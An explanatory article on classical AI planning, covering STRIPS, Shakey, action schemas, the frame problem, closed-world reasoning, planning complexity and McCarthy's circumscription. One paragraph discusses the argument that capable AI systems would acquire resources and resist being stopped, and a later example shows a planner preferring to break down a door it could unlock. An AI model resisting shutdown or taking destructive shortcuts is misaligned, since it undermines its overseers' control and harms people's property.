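# Closed action schemas and the frame problem in classical AI planning

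## What a classical planner is given and what it can choose from

Classical planning is a branch of artificial intelligence concerned with finding a sequence of actions that leads from a known starting situation to a goal. The program that does this, called a planner, is given a description of the starting situation, a set of actions with their effects written out, and the goal. It returns a plan, which is a sequence of these actions that achieves the goal according to their descriptions. The set is closed, meaning that the planner can use only the actions it contains and predicts only the effects written for each one. Specifying what an action leaves unchanged is harder than specifying what it changes. This difficulty, called the frame problem, did much to shape planning languages.

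A state describes how things stand at one moment. In the simplest planners, a state is a set of atoms, which are basic statements such as "the robot is at a" that are either true or false. An action leads from one state to another, and a goal is a condition that some states satisfy. Planning is then a search through states. It resembles finding a route on a map, except that the program has no map beforehand and works out each neighbouring state from the action descriptions as it goes.

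### Searching for a plan

*STRIPS* (Fikes and Nilsson, 1971), short for Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver, illustrates the search with a robot at place a and three boxes at places b, c and d. The goal is to have all three boxes in one place, no matter which. The robot can go from one place to another, or push a box from one place to another if the robot and the box start out together. Each kind of action is a template with blanks for the places and, for pushing, the box. Such a template is now usually called an action schema. Fikes and Nilsson called it an operator schema, and an operator once the blanks were filled with particular names.

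The crudest search would try every applicable operator from the starting state, then every applicable operator from each result, until it reached the goal. Fikes and Nilsson rejected this because a robot may have many applicable operators at every step, and the tree of possibilities soon becomes too large. STRIPS instead tries to prove that the goal already holds. When it fails, it keeps the unfinished proof as a record of what is missing, for instance that boxes 2 and 3 are not yet at b beside box 1. Only pushing changes where a box is, so the program selects "push box 2 to b". The robot must be at c, where box 2 stands, to do this, so being at c becomes a subgoal, and the robot can achieve it by going from a to c. Once box 2 is in place, the program returns to the original goal and handles box 3 in the same way. The finished plan has four steps: go to c, push box 2 to b, go to d, push box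 3 to b.

This strategy of finding a difference and then an action that reduces it is called means-ends analysis. STRIPS took it from the General Problem Solver, which Newell and Simon described in *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (1958).

The robot was Shakey, which the Stanford Research Institute (now SRI International) worked on from 1966 to 1972. According to SRI's *Shakey the Robot*, it was the first mobile robot that could perceive and reason about its surroundings. *Shakey*, a 2017 retrospective by Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues, some of whom built the robot, describes an electronics rack on wheels with sensors on top, which moved among large painted blocks in half a dozen rooms. The builders gave it no arm, to keep the mechanics simple. The software layers below the planner could reach only goals that a single preprogrammed action could achieve. The planner, STRIPS,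 combined these actions into sequences.

Fikes and Nilsson used the term "world model" for a set of logical formulas describing one moment, such as that the robot is at a, that box B is at b, and that an object in one place is not in another. The term now misleads because a learned world model, as the phrase is used today, is a predictor trained on data that takes a state and an action and returns what follows. In STRIPS, prediction is done by the operators, each of which turns one state description into the next, so the nearest counterpart to a learned world model is the full set of operators.

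### Operators and the routines behind them

Shakey's first planner, a theorem prover named QA3, treated a whole task as a single theorem to prove. Raphael (1970), in *Research and Applications*, reported that it became extremely inefficient in all but trivial cases, mostly because of the frame problem, and that it failed to separate planning a course of action from carrying it out. STRIPS separates the two, and Fikes and Nilsson ask the reader to keep the distinction in mind. Applying an operator is a step in planning, which computes a new description of the room without moving anything in it. Each operator corresponds to an action routine, a program that turns the robot's wheels. Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972), in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, treat the operator as a model of the routine, and that model can be wrong.

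The routine and the operator for going through a door show how much the two can differ. The routine, which Kuipers and colleagues reproduce, is a short table of conditions. The program scans it from the top, acts on the first condition that holds, and starts again. If Shakey is in front of an open door, it drives through. If it is only near an open door, it lines itself up, and if it is near a door whose status is unknown, it takes a picture. At a closed door the routine stops and reports failure. In every other case Shakey drives to a point near the door. The operator that Fikes and Nilsson printed in 1971 requires only that the robot be on the floor, next to the door, and in one of the two rooms that the door connects. Its effect is that the robot is in the other room. The operator doesn't require the door to be open, so a planner using it will plan to go through a closed door. The language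 could represent the door's status, since a fragment of Shakey's stored description, also in Kuipers and colleagues, has an atom for it, but this operator didn't use that atom.

The routines can also end in more ways than the operators allow for. In an appendix to Raphael's report, John Munson listed the possible outcomes of a command to roll forward. The robot might complete the distance, or complete it with its touch sensors pressed but overridden. It might stop because it bumped into something or because an object it was pushing had slipped away. Other codes covered running out of time, a stop order and a malfunction. The operator for going somewhere allows only one outcome, that the robot arrives. Shakey therefore needed another program, PLANEX, to check during execution whether each part of a plan had produced the expected results.

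"The robot's options" can mean two things. A represented option is a course of action that the planner's model can describe and whose outcome it predicts. A physically available option is one that the machine's body or interface could carry out, whether or not the model describes it. Driving across a room was both for Shakey. The interesting cases are options that are only represented or only physically available, and the Shakey papers record both kinds.

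Fikes and Nilsson gave STRIPS the task of turning on a light switch high on a wall. It took 113 seconds to find a six-step plan: go to a box, climb on it, climb off it, push it to the switch, climb on it again, and turn on the light. The first climb is unnecessary, and Fikes and Nilsson admit that the plan is not optimal. They also admit in a footnote that the robot could neither climb boxes nor work switches, so it could not have carried out four of the six steps. The planner had operators for these actions and used them like any others. In *STRIPS*, an earlier technical note under the same title, Nilsson and Fikes (1970) had even proposed "fictitious" operators with no routine behind them, which would let the planner assume that a subproblem has a solution and leave finding it until the robot gets there.

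Shakey could pivot about one wheel by holding it still and driving the other. Munson noted that nobody had yet needed this motion, so the software offered no command for it, and the planner could not be told about it. The omission probably mattered little, since a robot that can roll and turn on the spot can reach the same positions by other means, but planning could not have supplied the missing motion. Some researchers at the time wondered why anyone should build a program to chain operators when a programmer could write the longer procedures by hand. Fikes and Nilsson answered that any repertoire supplied in advance is finite, and that tasks just beyond it require combining what it contains. A planner can form an unlimited number of plans this way, because a plan may be of any length, but every plan still consists of operators from the list.

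### Three senses of "can"

Two years before STRIPS was published, McCarthy and Hayes (1969) asked in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* what it means for a deterministic machine to have options, since in one sense it can do only what it will do. They answered by imagining the machine's output lines cut and asking what some sequence of signals on those lines would bring about.

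In one example, three machines each hold a number that starts at 0. At every step, machine 2 adds to its number the signal from machine 1 and twice the signal from machine 3. Machine 1 in fact sends 2 and then always 1, while machine 3 always sends 0, so the number in machine 2 runs 0, 2, 3, 4 and is never 1. But machine 1 *can* bring it to 1, by sending 1 instead of 2 at the first step. Machine 3 cannot, because nothing it sends at the first step will keep the number below 2.

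What an agent can do depends on where one draws the boundary between the agent and its environment. If the boundary is at a person's joints, the person can jump over a building, since some sequence of joint motions would achieve that. If it is at the nerves that lead to the muscles, the person can't make the jump, but anybody can ride a unicycle. If it is where the will passes its decisions to the rest of the brain, a person who does not know the President's private telephone number cannot dial it. What is "physically available" to Shakey also depends on the boundary. Its options include the pivot if the boundary is at the wheel motors, but not if it is at the robot's four motion commands (tilt, pan, turn, roll).

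For a computer program McCarthy and Hayes list three things that "the program can achieve this" might mean. The labels here are not theirs.

- Existence: there is some subprogram, small enough to fit in memory, that would achieve the result if it were in memory and running. The program need not have it or contain any information about it.
- Proof: such a subprogram exists, and the information in memory implies that it will work, by a proof the program is capable of checking.
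- Search: the program's standard problem-solving procedure will find the subprogram if it ever takes up the result as a subgoal.

Suppose a robot with a hand is in front of a combination safe, an example McCarthy and Hayes use for a related point. The combination is 34125. The robot can open the safe in the existence sense, because one of the 100,000 five-digit sequences works and the hand can dial it. The robot cannot open it in the proof sense if nothing in its memory bears on the number. Now suppose its memory also holds the owner's postcode and house number, and the fact that the combination is their sum. The combination follows, and checking the proof takes one addition. Whether the robot can open the safe in the search sense still depends on its search procedure. It will fail if the procedure only looks for a stored sentence that gives the combination outright, or stops before putting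 these facts together.

Two programs that McCarthy and Hayes imagine in the same paper also illustrate the gap between proof and search. Their "reasoning program" looks for a strategy that it can prove will work, and then executes it. Their "Missouri program," whose motto is "Show me," only checks proofs that an experimenter supplies, and acts when it accepts one. Given the same facts about the safe, the Missouri program will open it only if someone else finds the proof.

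In real planners too, a fact can follow from the planner's description and still play no part in its plan. STRIPS spends a fixed amount of effort on each proof and, if it has not finished by then, treats the statement as not yet established. Fikes and Nilsson mention that an earlier theorem-proving planner by Cordell Green had not solved their version of the three-box problem, though it did solve a simpler one that needed only two actions. The four-step plan was possible, but the program's search did not reach it. For the light-switch problem, the standard procedure did find a plan that was provably correct given the operators. But the proof relied on the operators' descriptions of Shakey's actions, and Shakey could not turn on the light in any of the three senses, because each requires a subprogram that actually works.

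These distinctions bear on a well-known argument about the risks of advanced AI. According to the argument, almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without interference, so a sufficiently capable system will tend to acquire resources and resist being stopped. The step from "this would help" to "the system will try it" assumes that the system can consider the means in question. This is "can" in the search sense, so it is not enough that the hardware would permit the action. The seven operators that STRIPS had for its published tasks cover moving about, pushing, climbing and switching on lights. None of them concerns the robot's power supply or the people in charge of it, so no plan built from them can aim at protecting the power supply or obstructing those people. A person who wants to know what such a planner might attempt can start by reading its list of operators. McCarthy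 and Hayes worried about the opposite case as early as 1969. They wrote that if intelligence came from mutating programs in a demanding environment, the result might be intelligent in a way its designer did not understand, and "might get out of control".

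## How an action schema works and which states it can reach

A list of operators shows which single steps a planner can take. The states it can reach by combining those steps depend on the initial state and on how each step changes the state. Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, defines a planning problem as a finite set of atoms, a finite set of actions, the atoms that are true at the start, and a goal, which names atoms that must be true and atoms that must be false.

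Suppose a locked door separates two rooms. A robot, a key and a box are in room 1, and the goal is for the robot to be in room 2. Eight atoms are enough to describe this. Six give positions, with one atom for each object in each room, and the other two are "holding the key" and "door unlocked". At the start, only the three atoms that place the robot, key and box in room 1 are true. The door counts as locked because "door unlocked" is missing from the state, and under the closed-world assumption a missing atom is false.

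The robot has five action schemas, in which r and s are blanks for two different rooms.

| Schema | Preconditions | Add list | Delete list |
|---|---|---|---|
| pick(r) | robot in r, key in r | holding the key | key in r |
| drop(r) | robot in r, holding the key | key in r | holding the key |
| unlock(r) | robot in r, holding the key | door unlocked | nothing |
| go(r, s) | robot in r, door unlocked | robot in s | robot in r |
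| push(r, s) | robot in r, box in r, door unlocked | robot in s, box in s | robot in r, box in r |

No schema has "door unlocked" on its delete list, so once the door is unlocked it stays that way.

### The transition rule

An action is applicable in a state if all its preconditions are true there. To get the next state, the planner takes the old one, removes the atoms on the delete list and puts in the atoms on the add list:

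next state = (old state − delete list) ∪ add list

Picking up the key in room 1, for example, removes "key in room 1" from the state and adds "holding the key". The next state contains "robot in room 1", "box in room 1" and "holding the key".

Bylander reverses the order of the rule, adding atoms before deleting them. The result is the same because his definition forbids an action from both adding and deleting an atom. Without that condition, the order would matter. For example, "Go from room 1 to room 1" would have "robot in room 1" on both lists, so deleting first would leave the robot in room 1, while adding first would leave it in no room. This is why go and push need two different rooms. Bylander also lets a plan include an action whose preconditions fail, in which case nothing happens. Most descriptions forbid such an action, but the same states are reachable either way.

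Under the STRIPS assumption, an action changes only the atoms on its add and delete lists, and all other atoms carry over. Fikes and Nilsson presented this in their 1970 note as a convention for avoiding the frame problem, since it spares the planner from repeatedly proving that unaffected things have stayed the same. For example, when the robot goes to room 2, the box stays in room 1 because the lists for go don't mention the box.

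The convention works only if the author gets the lists right. Pick deletes the key's position, so a key in the robot's hand is in no room, and go can move the robot without mentioning the key. If the author forgot that deletion, the robot could pick up the key, unlock the door, go to room 2 and drop the key there. The transition rule doesn't check for contradictions, so the resulting state would have the key in both rooms.

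Writing a complete delete list can be awkward. Fikes and Nilsson give the example of a robot that drives somewhere and ends up facing a new direction. The operator has no parameter for the old direction, so they allowed a wildcard on the delete list, which removes any statement about which way the robot faces. Facts derived from other facts can also become false. If the planner has worked out from two boxes' positions that they are next to each other, that conclusion no longer holds once the robot pushes one away. STRIPS therefore recorded which basic facts each derived fact depended on and checked that those basic facts still held before using the derived one.

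Deletion also meant something slightly different in STRIPS than it does in the simplest planners. STRIPS deleted formulas that might no longer be true, so after the robot had driven somewhere, the program had no information about the robot's direction. In the simplest planners, a state is a set of atoms and any missing atom is false, so the same deletion would mean that the robot faces no direction.

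### Filling in the blanks and searching

A schema with its blanks filled is a ground action. With two rooms, each of the five schemas can be filled in two ways, giving ten ground actions. For a table with b blocks that a robot can stack, Bylander counts b² + b atoms and b³ − b² ground actions. Three blocks need 12 atoms and 18 actions, and a hundred blocks need 10,100 atoms and 990,000 actions. Each further blank in a schema multiplies the number of ground actions.

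Many planners fill in all the blanks before they start searching. STRIPS filled them in during the search, working back from the goal. In the locked-door problem, the goal is "robot in room 2". The action go adds "robot in s", and matching this to the goal fills s with room 2. Its preconditions are "robot in room 1", which is already true, and "door unlocked", which is not. Only unlock adds "door unlocked", and it requires "holding the key". Only pick adds "holding the key", and the preconditions of pick(room 1) already hold. The planner can now apply pick(room 1), unlock(room 1) and go(room 1, room 2), in that order. Later researchers call a fact like "door unlocked" a landmark, because it must be true at some point in every plan for the problem.

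Push also adds "robot in room 2", so STRIPS has to decide which branch to develop first. Fikes and Nilsson used a score based partly on how many goals remained and how complex the unfinished proof was. The score affects how soon STRIPS finds a plan and which plan it finds first, but not which plans exist.

### PDDL

Most later planners read their problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language, or PDDL. Ghallab, Howe and colleagues (1998), in *PDDL*, published it as the common notation for a planning competition, so that different programs could attempt the same problems. They meant it to express only the "physics" of a domain, that is, which actions are possible and what they do. Advice about which action to use for which goal was left for each planner's own extensions. In PDDL the go schema looks like this:

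```
(:action go
  :parameters (?r ?s)
  :precondition (and (robot-in ?r) (door-unlocked)
                     (not (= ?r ?s)))
  :effect (and (robot-in ?s) (not (robot-in ?r))))
```

PDDL has no separate delete list. Instead, a deleted fact appears in the action's effect with "not" in front of it. PDDL keeps the STRIPS assumption that anything the effect does not mention stays as it was. An action with no precondition is always possible.

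PDDL also allows effects that depend on the situation. In the manual's example, moving a briefcase also moves its contents. A paycheck is in the briefcase at home, and the goal is to get the briefcase and a dictionary to the office while leaving the paycheck at home. A planner has to take the paycheck out, put the dictionary in and then move the briefcase. The same move action covers both objects because its effect applies to whatever is inside at the time.

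The 2002 version of PDDL added numerical variables and actions that take time and can overlap, according to *PDDL2.1*, a page from ICAPS, the main conference series on automated planning. But Australian National University's *Writing Planning Domains and Problems in PDDL* reports that most planners supported only the STRIPS subset or a small extension of it.

### The fourteen reachable states

Eight atoms, each true or false, allow 2⁸ = 256 combinations. Only 24 make physical sense, with the robot and the box each in one room and the key either in one room or in the robot's hand. The planner has no rule against the other 232, but they never arise because the starting state is one of the 24 and every action that adds a position deletes the old one.

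From the starting state, the ten ground actions can reach 14 of the 24. These 14 are the reachable set.

| State | Robot | Key | Box | Door | Fewest steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | room 1 | room 1 | room 1 | locked | 0 |
| 2 | room 1 | held | room 1 | locked | 1 |
| 3 | room 1 | held | room 1 | unlocked | 2 |
| 4 | room 1 | room 1 | room 1 | unlocked | 3 |
| 5 | room 2 | held | room 1 | unlocked | 3 |
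| 6 | room 2 | held | room 2 | unlocked | 3 |
| 7 | room 2 | room 1 | room 1 | unlocked | 4 |
| 8 | room 2 | room 1 | room 2 | unlocked | 4 |
| 9 | room 2 | room 2 | room 1 | unlocked | 4 |
| 10 | room 2 | room 2 | room 2 | unlocked | 4 |
| 11 | room 1 | held | room 2 | unlocked | 4 |
| 12 | room 1 | room 1 | room 2 | unlocked | 5 |
| 13 | room 1 | room 2 | room 1 | unlocked | 5 |
| 14 | room 1 | room 2 | room 2 | unlocked | 5 |

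While the door is locked, the robot can only pick up the key and put it down again, which gives two states. Once the door is unlocked, all twelve sensible arrangements of robot, key and box are possible. In the ten unreachable sensible states, the door is locked and something is already in room 2.

The goal holds in the six states with the robot in room 2. The nearest are states 5 and 6, three steps from the start. The plan given above leads to state 5. Replacing its last step with push(room 1, room 2) leads to state 6, where the box is also in room 2. The goal does not include the box's location, so both plans are correct, and no shorter plan exists.

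### Without the key

If the starting state lacks "key in room 1" but is otherwise the same, none of the ten ground actions is applicable. Pick requires a key in the room, drop and unlock require one in the hand, and go and push require an unlocked door. The reachable set therefore contains only the starting state, and the planner correctly reports that no plan exists.

A real robot in that room might still get through by ramming the door with the box, using the same motors and a similar motion to pushing the box across the floor. But the push schema only covers moving the box between rooms through an unlocked door, and no schema specifies what happens when the box hits a locked one. Because ramming isn't represented, a longer search won't find it.

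The author can add it with one more schema. Ram(r) requires the robot and the box to be in r, adds "door unlocked" and deletes nothing. The atom now has to mean that the door no longer blocks the way, whether or not the lock has turned. Without a key, the planner can now reach five states: the starting state and the four arrangements of robot and box after the door has been rammed. The robot is in room 2 in two of them. The shortest plans for getting it there have two steps, for example ram(room 1) followed by go(room 1, room 2).

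Whether this would work is a separate matter. The schema asserts that the door gives way, and a strong enough door would not.

### What a complete search guarantees

A search procedure is complete if it finds a plan whenever one exists. Breadth-first search is a simple example. It checks every state one step from the start, then every state two steps away, and so on, skipping states it has already seen. Since there are finitely many atoms, and so finitely many states, the search eventually either reaches the goal or runs out of new states. If it runs out, no plan exists. Because it checks nearer states first, the first plan it finds is also a shortest one.

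The guarantee covers only sequences of described actions with described effects. If a complete planner finds no plan in the keyless room, the five schemas cannot get the robot into room 2 from that start, but the robot might still get there through an action or effect that the schemas leave out. A plan that is correct under the description can also fail in practice, as the two-step ramming plan would if the real door held.

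Completeness does not put a useful limit on how long the search takes. According to Boutilier's *CSC 384 Lecture Slides* (2002), even a trivial robot domain can have about 40 atoms, which allow 2⁴⁰, or roughly a trillion, combinations of truth values. Practical planners therefore use heuristics, and some give up completeness, as STRIPS does by limiting proof effort.

### How hard it is to tell whether a plan exists

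Bylander proved that deciding whether a planning problem has a solution is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with memory that grows at most polynomially with the size of the input, with no limit on time. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in the class, because every other problem in it can be translated efficiently into any of them.

One half of the proof shows that modest memory is enough. With n atoms there are 2ⁿ states, so a plan of 2ⁿ steps or more must visit some state twice, and the steps between the two visits can be cut. So if any plan exists, there is one with fewer than 2ⁿ steps. To search for it without storing it, the computer tries every state as a possible halfway point and checks whether a plan of half the length leads there from the start, and another from there to the goal. It checks each half the same way. About n halvings bring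 the length down to a single step, so the computer needs to remember only about n halfway states at a time, although the search takes an enormous amount of time.

The other half shows that planning problems can be as hard as any problem in PSPACE. Bylander encoded a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, as a planning problem. Some atoms represent which symbol is on which square, and others represent the position and internal state of the head. Three actions reproduce one step of the machine. The first combines the head's state and the symbol under it into a single atom, the second overwrites the symbol, and the third moves the head. The goal is an atom meaning that the machine accepts its input, so a plan exists exactly when the machine accepts. If the machine uses a limited stretch of tape, the number of actions stays manageable, even though the computation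 may be extremely long.

None of these actions needs more than two preconditions and two effects. In the locked-door problem, every action except push is also within that limit. A problem can therefore be hard even when its schemas are small. Bylander also found restrictions that make planning easier. If actions never delete anything, a plan needs at most as many steps as there are atoms, and the problem is NP-complete, which researchers believe is easier than PSPACE-complete but still intractable in the worst case. Planning takes only polynomial time if, for instance, no action has preconditions, or if every action has one effect and requires only that certain atoms be true. These restrictions would exclude most problems people want to solve. Go violates both of the last two, since it has preconditions and changes two atoms.

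In *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS¹₁*, Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026) studied actions with a single precondition and a single effect, either of which may be negative. Planning with such actions is at least NP-hard, but its exact complexity is unknown. They asked how long a shortest plan can get, and answered this for small cases with a SAT solver, a program that searches for true and false values that make a logical formula true. The maximum is 29 steps with five atoms and 39 with six, so a problem with 64 states can require a plan that passes through 40 of them. Confirming that no six-atom problem needs a longer plan took about two weeks on one processor core. For seven atoms they found a plan of 50 steps but could not prove that it was the longest.

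All this concerns the worst case. Bylander showed elsewhere that most problems drawn from certain random distributions can be solved efficiently, and nobody has proved that PSPACE-complete problems need more than polynomial time. But his worst-case result makes it unlikely that any fast general method can determine what a list of actions allows.

### Plans the author did not foresee

In a closed model, the modeler writes the actions and the planner combines them. Ten ground actions allow 10⁵ = 100,000 sequences of five, most of them inapplicable or pointless. No modeler goes through them all, so a plan can surprise even a modeler who knows every schema.

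Fikes and Nilsson worked through an early case on paper in 1970, before their program was finished. A robot was at place a, object B at b and object C at c. The goal was to have B at k and C anywhere except c. The planner had two operators, one for going and one for pushing. The plan was to go to c, push C to b, and push B from there to k. Neither the goal nor the operators required C to go to b. The planner left C's destination blank until the plan required the robot to be beside B, then chose b because pushing C there would also bring the robot to B.

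The ramming schema could also surprise its author with an unwanted plan. Suppose the author adds it for the keyless room and then puts the key back. The reachable set is the same 14 states as before, because every state reachable by ramming can also be reached with the key. But the shortest plan is now to ram the door, which takes two steps instead of three. A planner that looks for the fewest steps will therefore break down the door even though the key is in the room. The author may have meant ramming as a last resort, but the description doesn't encode that preference, and it has no atom for damage to the door.

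An author worried about a particular outcome can check for it by making it the goal and running a complete planner. With the original five schemas, a search for a state with the robot in room 2 and the door still locked covers all 14 states and finds none, so the description cannot produce that outcome from that start. For a large model, though, this check is also a plan-existence problem, so Bylander's result applies to it too. The check also helps only with outcomes that the author has thought of and that the atoms can express.

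## How facts, objects and means are closed off

When a complete planner reports that the robot without a key cannot enter room 2, that result depends on three assumptions about what the description leaves out.

- Unlisted facts are false. The planner takes the door to be locked and never considers that somebody may have left it open.
- Unlisted objects do not exist. The room has no window, and no spare key lies under the box.
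- Unlisted actions are unavailable. The robot can't ram the door.

These assumptions restrict different parts of the model, though people often confuse them because each treats whatever is left out as false or nonexistent. Closing the facts fixes the truth value of every atom. Closing the objects limits what can fill a schema's parameters, and closing the actions limits which steps lead from one state to another. An author can drop one assumption and keep the others. For example, a planner could allow that a door might be unlocked, but it still couldn't plan to climb through a window or ram the door if the model included no window and no ramming action.

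### Unlisted facts

Reiter (1977) named the closed-world assumption and gave it an exact form in *On Closed World Data Bases*, which deals with programs that answer questions from a database. An airline records only the flights it runs, which are far fewer than those it doesn't. Someone who finds no entry for Air Canada flight 103 between Vancouver and Toulouse therefore concludes that the flight does not connect them.

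Reiter's rule treats an atom as false if it cannot be proved from the database. A proof can use general rules as well as stored entries. If the database contains the rule "Foobar Inc. supplies all widgets", then "Foobar supplies widget 1" counts as true even though nobody entered that pair.

One of his examples has four teachers (a, b, c, d) and three students (A, B, C). The stored facts are that a teaches A and B, b teaches B, and c teaches C. In ordinary logic, a query for the teachers who do not teach B returns nobody, because the stored facts do not rule out that c and d teach B. Under the closed-world assumption, the query returns c and d. Without the assumption, the database would also need eight negative facts, one for each of the other teacher-student pairs. The assumption is safe only if the stored facts are complete. If the person entering the data did not know whether a teaches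 C, leaving the pair out would amount to a claim that a does not.

The database also lists who the teachers are, which is a separate closure. Another of Reiter's examples closes the set of people but leaves some facts open. Four people are each in one of two cities, B or V. The database places the first in B and the second in V, but doesn't record which city the other two are in. By ordinary logic, we can conclude only that each of those two is in B or V, but we can rule out a fifth person in either city.

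The closed-world assumption can also produce a contradiction. Suppose a database contains only the statement "the key is in room 1 or the key is in room 2". Neither half follows from the database, so the assumption makes both halves false, which contradicts the statement.

Reiter proved that a consistent Horn database stays consistent under the closed-world assumption. A Horn database contains only statements with at most one positive atom, which come in three forms: a plain atom, a rule such as "if P and Q, then R", or a prohibition such as "not both P and Q". All three hold when every provable atom is true and every other atom is false. Plain atoms are provable, so they are true. Each rule holds because if its conditions are provable, so is its conclusion. Each prohibition holds because if all its atoms were provable, the database would have been inconsistent from the start. This assignment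 of truth values fails for "P or Q", which has two positive atoms, because neither is provable and so both are false. A planner that represents its state as a set of atoms has a Horn database containing only plain atoms, so the assumption cannot make it inconsistent.

### What STRIPS assumed

The original STRIPS stored arbitrary formulas of first-order logic, and Fikes and Nilsson required it to prove a precondition before applying an operator. UT Austin's course page *Planning* describes each STRIPS world model as "a set of ground predicates", a common error that reads this later kind of state back into the original system. STRIPS had to prove negative facts too. From "box B is at b" and the general rule that an object in one place is not in a different place, it could prove that B is not at c. Without the first formula, it could prove neither that B is at c nor that it isn't. Later planners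 would take "B is at c" to be false, which they can do because classical planning assumes complete information about the initial state, as described in Linköping University's *Classical Planning Problems and PDDL* (2019).

Vladimir Lifschitz analysed the trouble caused by arbitrary formulas in *On the Semantics of STRIPS* (1987). His main point, which McCarthy had already credited to him in *Formalization of STRIPS in Situation Calculus* (1985), is that adding a true formula to the description can make it inconsistent later. Suppose box B is at b, and someone adds the true formula "B is not at c". When the robot pushes B from b to c, the push operator deletes "B is at b" and adds "B is at c", but "B is not at c" stays because it is on no delete list. STRIPS proves a goal by showing that the description and the goal's negation contradict each other, so any goal would pass once the description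 contradicts itself.

The remedy is to restrict which formulas an operator may add. *Theory Lifschitz_Consistency*, a version of Lifschitz's argument written for the proof assistant Isabelle, represents a real action as a function from states to states and sets out when an operator describes that action correctly. Any atom that was true before the action and is not on the delete list must still be true afterwards. The add list may contain only atoms, and all of them must be true after the action. If all the operators meet these conditions and the initial description is correct, any plan the operators allow can really be carried out, and its predicted result is true.

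Some more complex formulas would be safe too. For example, in a world where nothing is ever in two places, the rule stating this would be safe because it holds in every state. "B is not at c" can cause difficulty because it holds in some states and not in others. Independent atoms avoid this difficulty because, as McCarthy observes, a program can add or delete each one without affecting the rest. In *STRIPS, a retrospective*, Fikes and Nilsson (1993) called their own solution to the frame problem "vague and flawed" and credited Lifschitz with making the ideas precise.

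### The missionaries and cannibals

John McCarthy used an old puzzle to study what a problem statement leaves out. Three missionaries and three cannibals come to a river, where there is a rowboat that seats two. If the cannibals ever outnumber the missionaries on either bank, they will eat the missionaries. The task is to find a way for everyone to cross.

Saul Amarel had reduced the puzzle to three numbers: the missionaries, cannibals and boats on the starting bank. The start is 331 and the goal is 000. Each number of people can be 0 to 3 and there is one boat, so there are 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 combinations, some of them forbidden. A simple search finds a solution with eleven crossings:

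331 → 310 → 321 → 300 → 311 → 110 → 221 → 020 → 031 → 010 → 021 → 000

In *Circumscription*, McCarthy (1980) asked what justifies going from the English text to these triples. He imagined a solver who suggests walking half a mile upstream and crossing by a bridge. Told that the puzzle mentions no bridge, the solver replies that it doesn't rule one out. If whoever posed the puzzle then excludes bridges, the solver suggests a helicopter, then a winged horse, then having the others hang onto the outside of the boat while two people row. Shown the standard solution, the solver objects that the boat might leak or have no oars, or that a sea monster might swallow it.

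These suggestions violate different closure assumptions. The bridge, the helicopter and the winged horse are unlisted objects that each provide a new way across. Hanging onto the boat involves only the people and the boat already in the puzzle, so a complete list of objects would not exclude it, and only a closed list of actions does. The leak is an unlisted fact about a listed object. The sea monster is an unlisted object that acts on its own. Classical planning also excludes such independent action, since Fikes and Nilsson list among the STRIPS assumptions that nothing changes except through the planned actions.

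Amarel's triples cannot represent a bridge or a leak, and the only moves are the five ways of putting one or two people in the boat. McCarthy had already complained in an early draft, *Representation of the Missionaries and Cannibals Problem* (1972), that such a formulation is "not the problem but the solution". Finding the eleven crossings is easy once someone has decided what counts as a state and a move. McCarthy wanted a program that could make that decision from the facts and general knowledge about rivers and boats.

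### Circumscription

His proposal was circumscription, a rule for concluding that the things which the facts force to have a property are the only things that have it. Let F(P) be the stated facts about a property P, and let F(Q) be the same facts with another property Q in place of P. Circumscribing P allows a program to assume, for any Q it chooses:

if F(Q) is true, and everything that is Q is also P, then everything that is P is also Q

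In other words, if Q satisfies all the stated facts about P, and everything that has Q also has P, then everything that has P also has Q. Suppose P is the property of being a block, and the facts are that a, b and c are blocks. Let Q be the property of being a, b or c. F(Q) is true because a, b and c all have Q, and everything that has Q is a block, so a, b and c are the only blocks. If someone adds the fact that another object, d, is a block, the argument no longer works, because F(Q) would then require d to be a, b or c.

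Circumscription also works when a fact contains "or". If the only fact is that a is a block or b is a block, circumscription implies that either a is the only block or b is. It keeps what is true in every smallest arrangement that fits the facts, and here there are two, one with only a and one with only b. Reiter's rule would make both "a is a block" and "b is a block" false, which contradicts the fact.

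McCarthy used another blocks example to separate closing the facts from closing the objects. A program that assumes one block is not on another unless told otherwise can conclude, of each block it can name, that it isn't on block A. But it cannot conclude that no blocks are on A, because there might be blocks it has no name for. Circumscription allows the second conclusion too. One form of it, domain circumscription, assumes that the known objects are the only ones.

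In the river puzzle, circumscription lets a program conclude that there is no bridge. If someone adds "there is a bridge", the program can no longer draw that conclusion. In ordinary logic, anything that follows from a set of statements still follows when more are added, so if "there is no bridge" followed from the puzzle, adding a bridge would produce a contradiction. But a bridge a mile upstream is consistent with the text. The conclusion must therefore come from a nonmonotonic rule, one whose conclusions new information can cancel.

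How much to trust such a conclusion depends on the setting. The 1972 draft contrasts a person reading the puzzle with a man at the river whom the missionaries ask for advice. The man would probably ask whether there was a bridge, while the reader would reject the question as against the spirit of the puzzle. By 1980 McCarthy was calling circumscription a rule of inference in puzzles and a rule of conjecture in life. A program might act on the conjecture at once or look for more facts first. A classical planner always treats its problem description as complete, as the reader does, even when it controls a robot in the real world.

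Some people suggested to McCarthy that a program could instead treat the bridge as improbable. He replied that it makes little sense to assign a probability to the puzzle's strange situation as a whole. He also argued that people settle on the normal interpretation before they even think of bridges and sea monsters. The second reply seems stronger, because a probability calculation covers only the possibilities someone has already listed.

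### The qualification problem

Closing the facts does not settle the solver's complaint about oars, because the result depends on how the author words the atoms. If the atom "the boat leaks" is absent, the boat is sound, but if the atom "there are oars" is absent, there are no oars.

To row across a river, one needs oars and rowlocks that are present, unbroken and fit each other. The qualification problem is that one can always think of another requirement, and a rule that included them all would be almost impossible to apply. McCarthy instead wrote that a boat can be used to cross a river unless something prevents it, and then circumscribed the things that prevent it. If the facts don't imply any obstacle, the program concludes that the boat is usable. The drawback is that "something wrong with the boat" has to be treated as a kind of object, with a lack of oars as an example.

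McCarthy worked out an example with stacking blocks. Moving x onto y puts x on y unless something prevents it. His axioms list the possible obstacles: one of the two is not a block, something is on top of one of them, or x is too heavy. A program planning to move A onto C circumscribes "prevents", so it needs to rule out only these obstacles. McCarthy notes that whether its conclusion is true depends on how well it has gathered the relevant facts. If somebody has glued A to the table and no sentence mentions glue, the program will wrongly conclude that the move will work.

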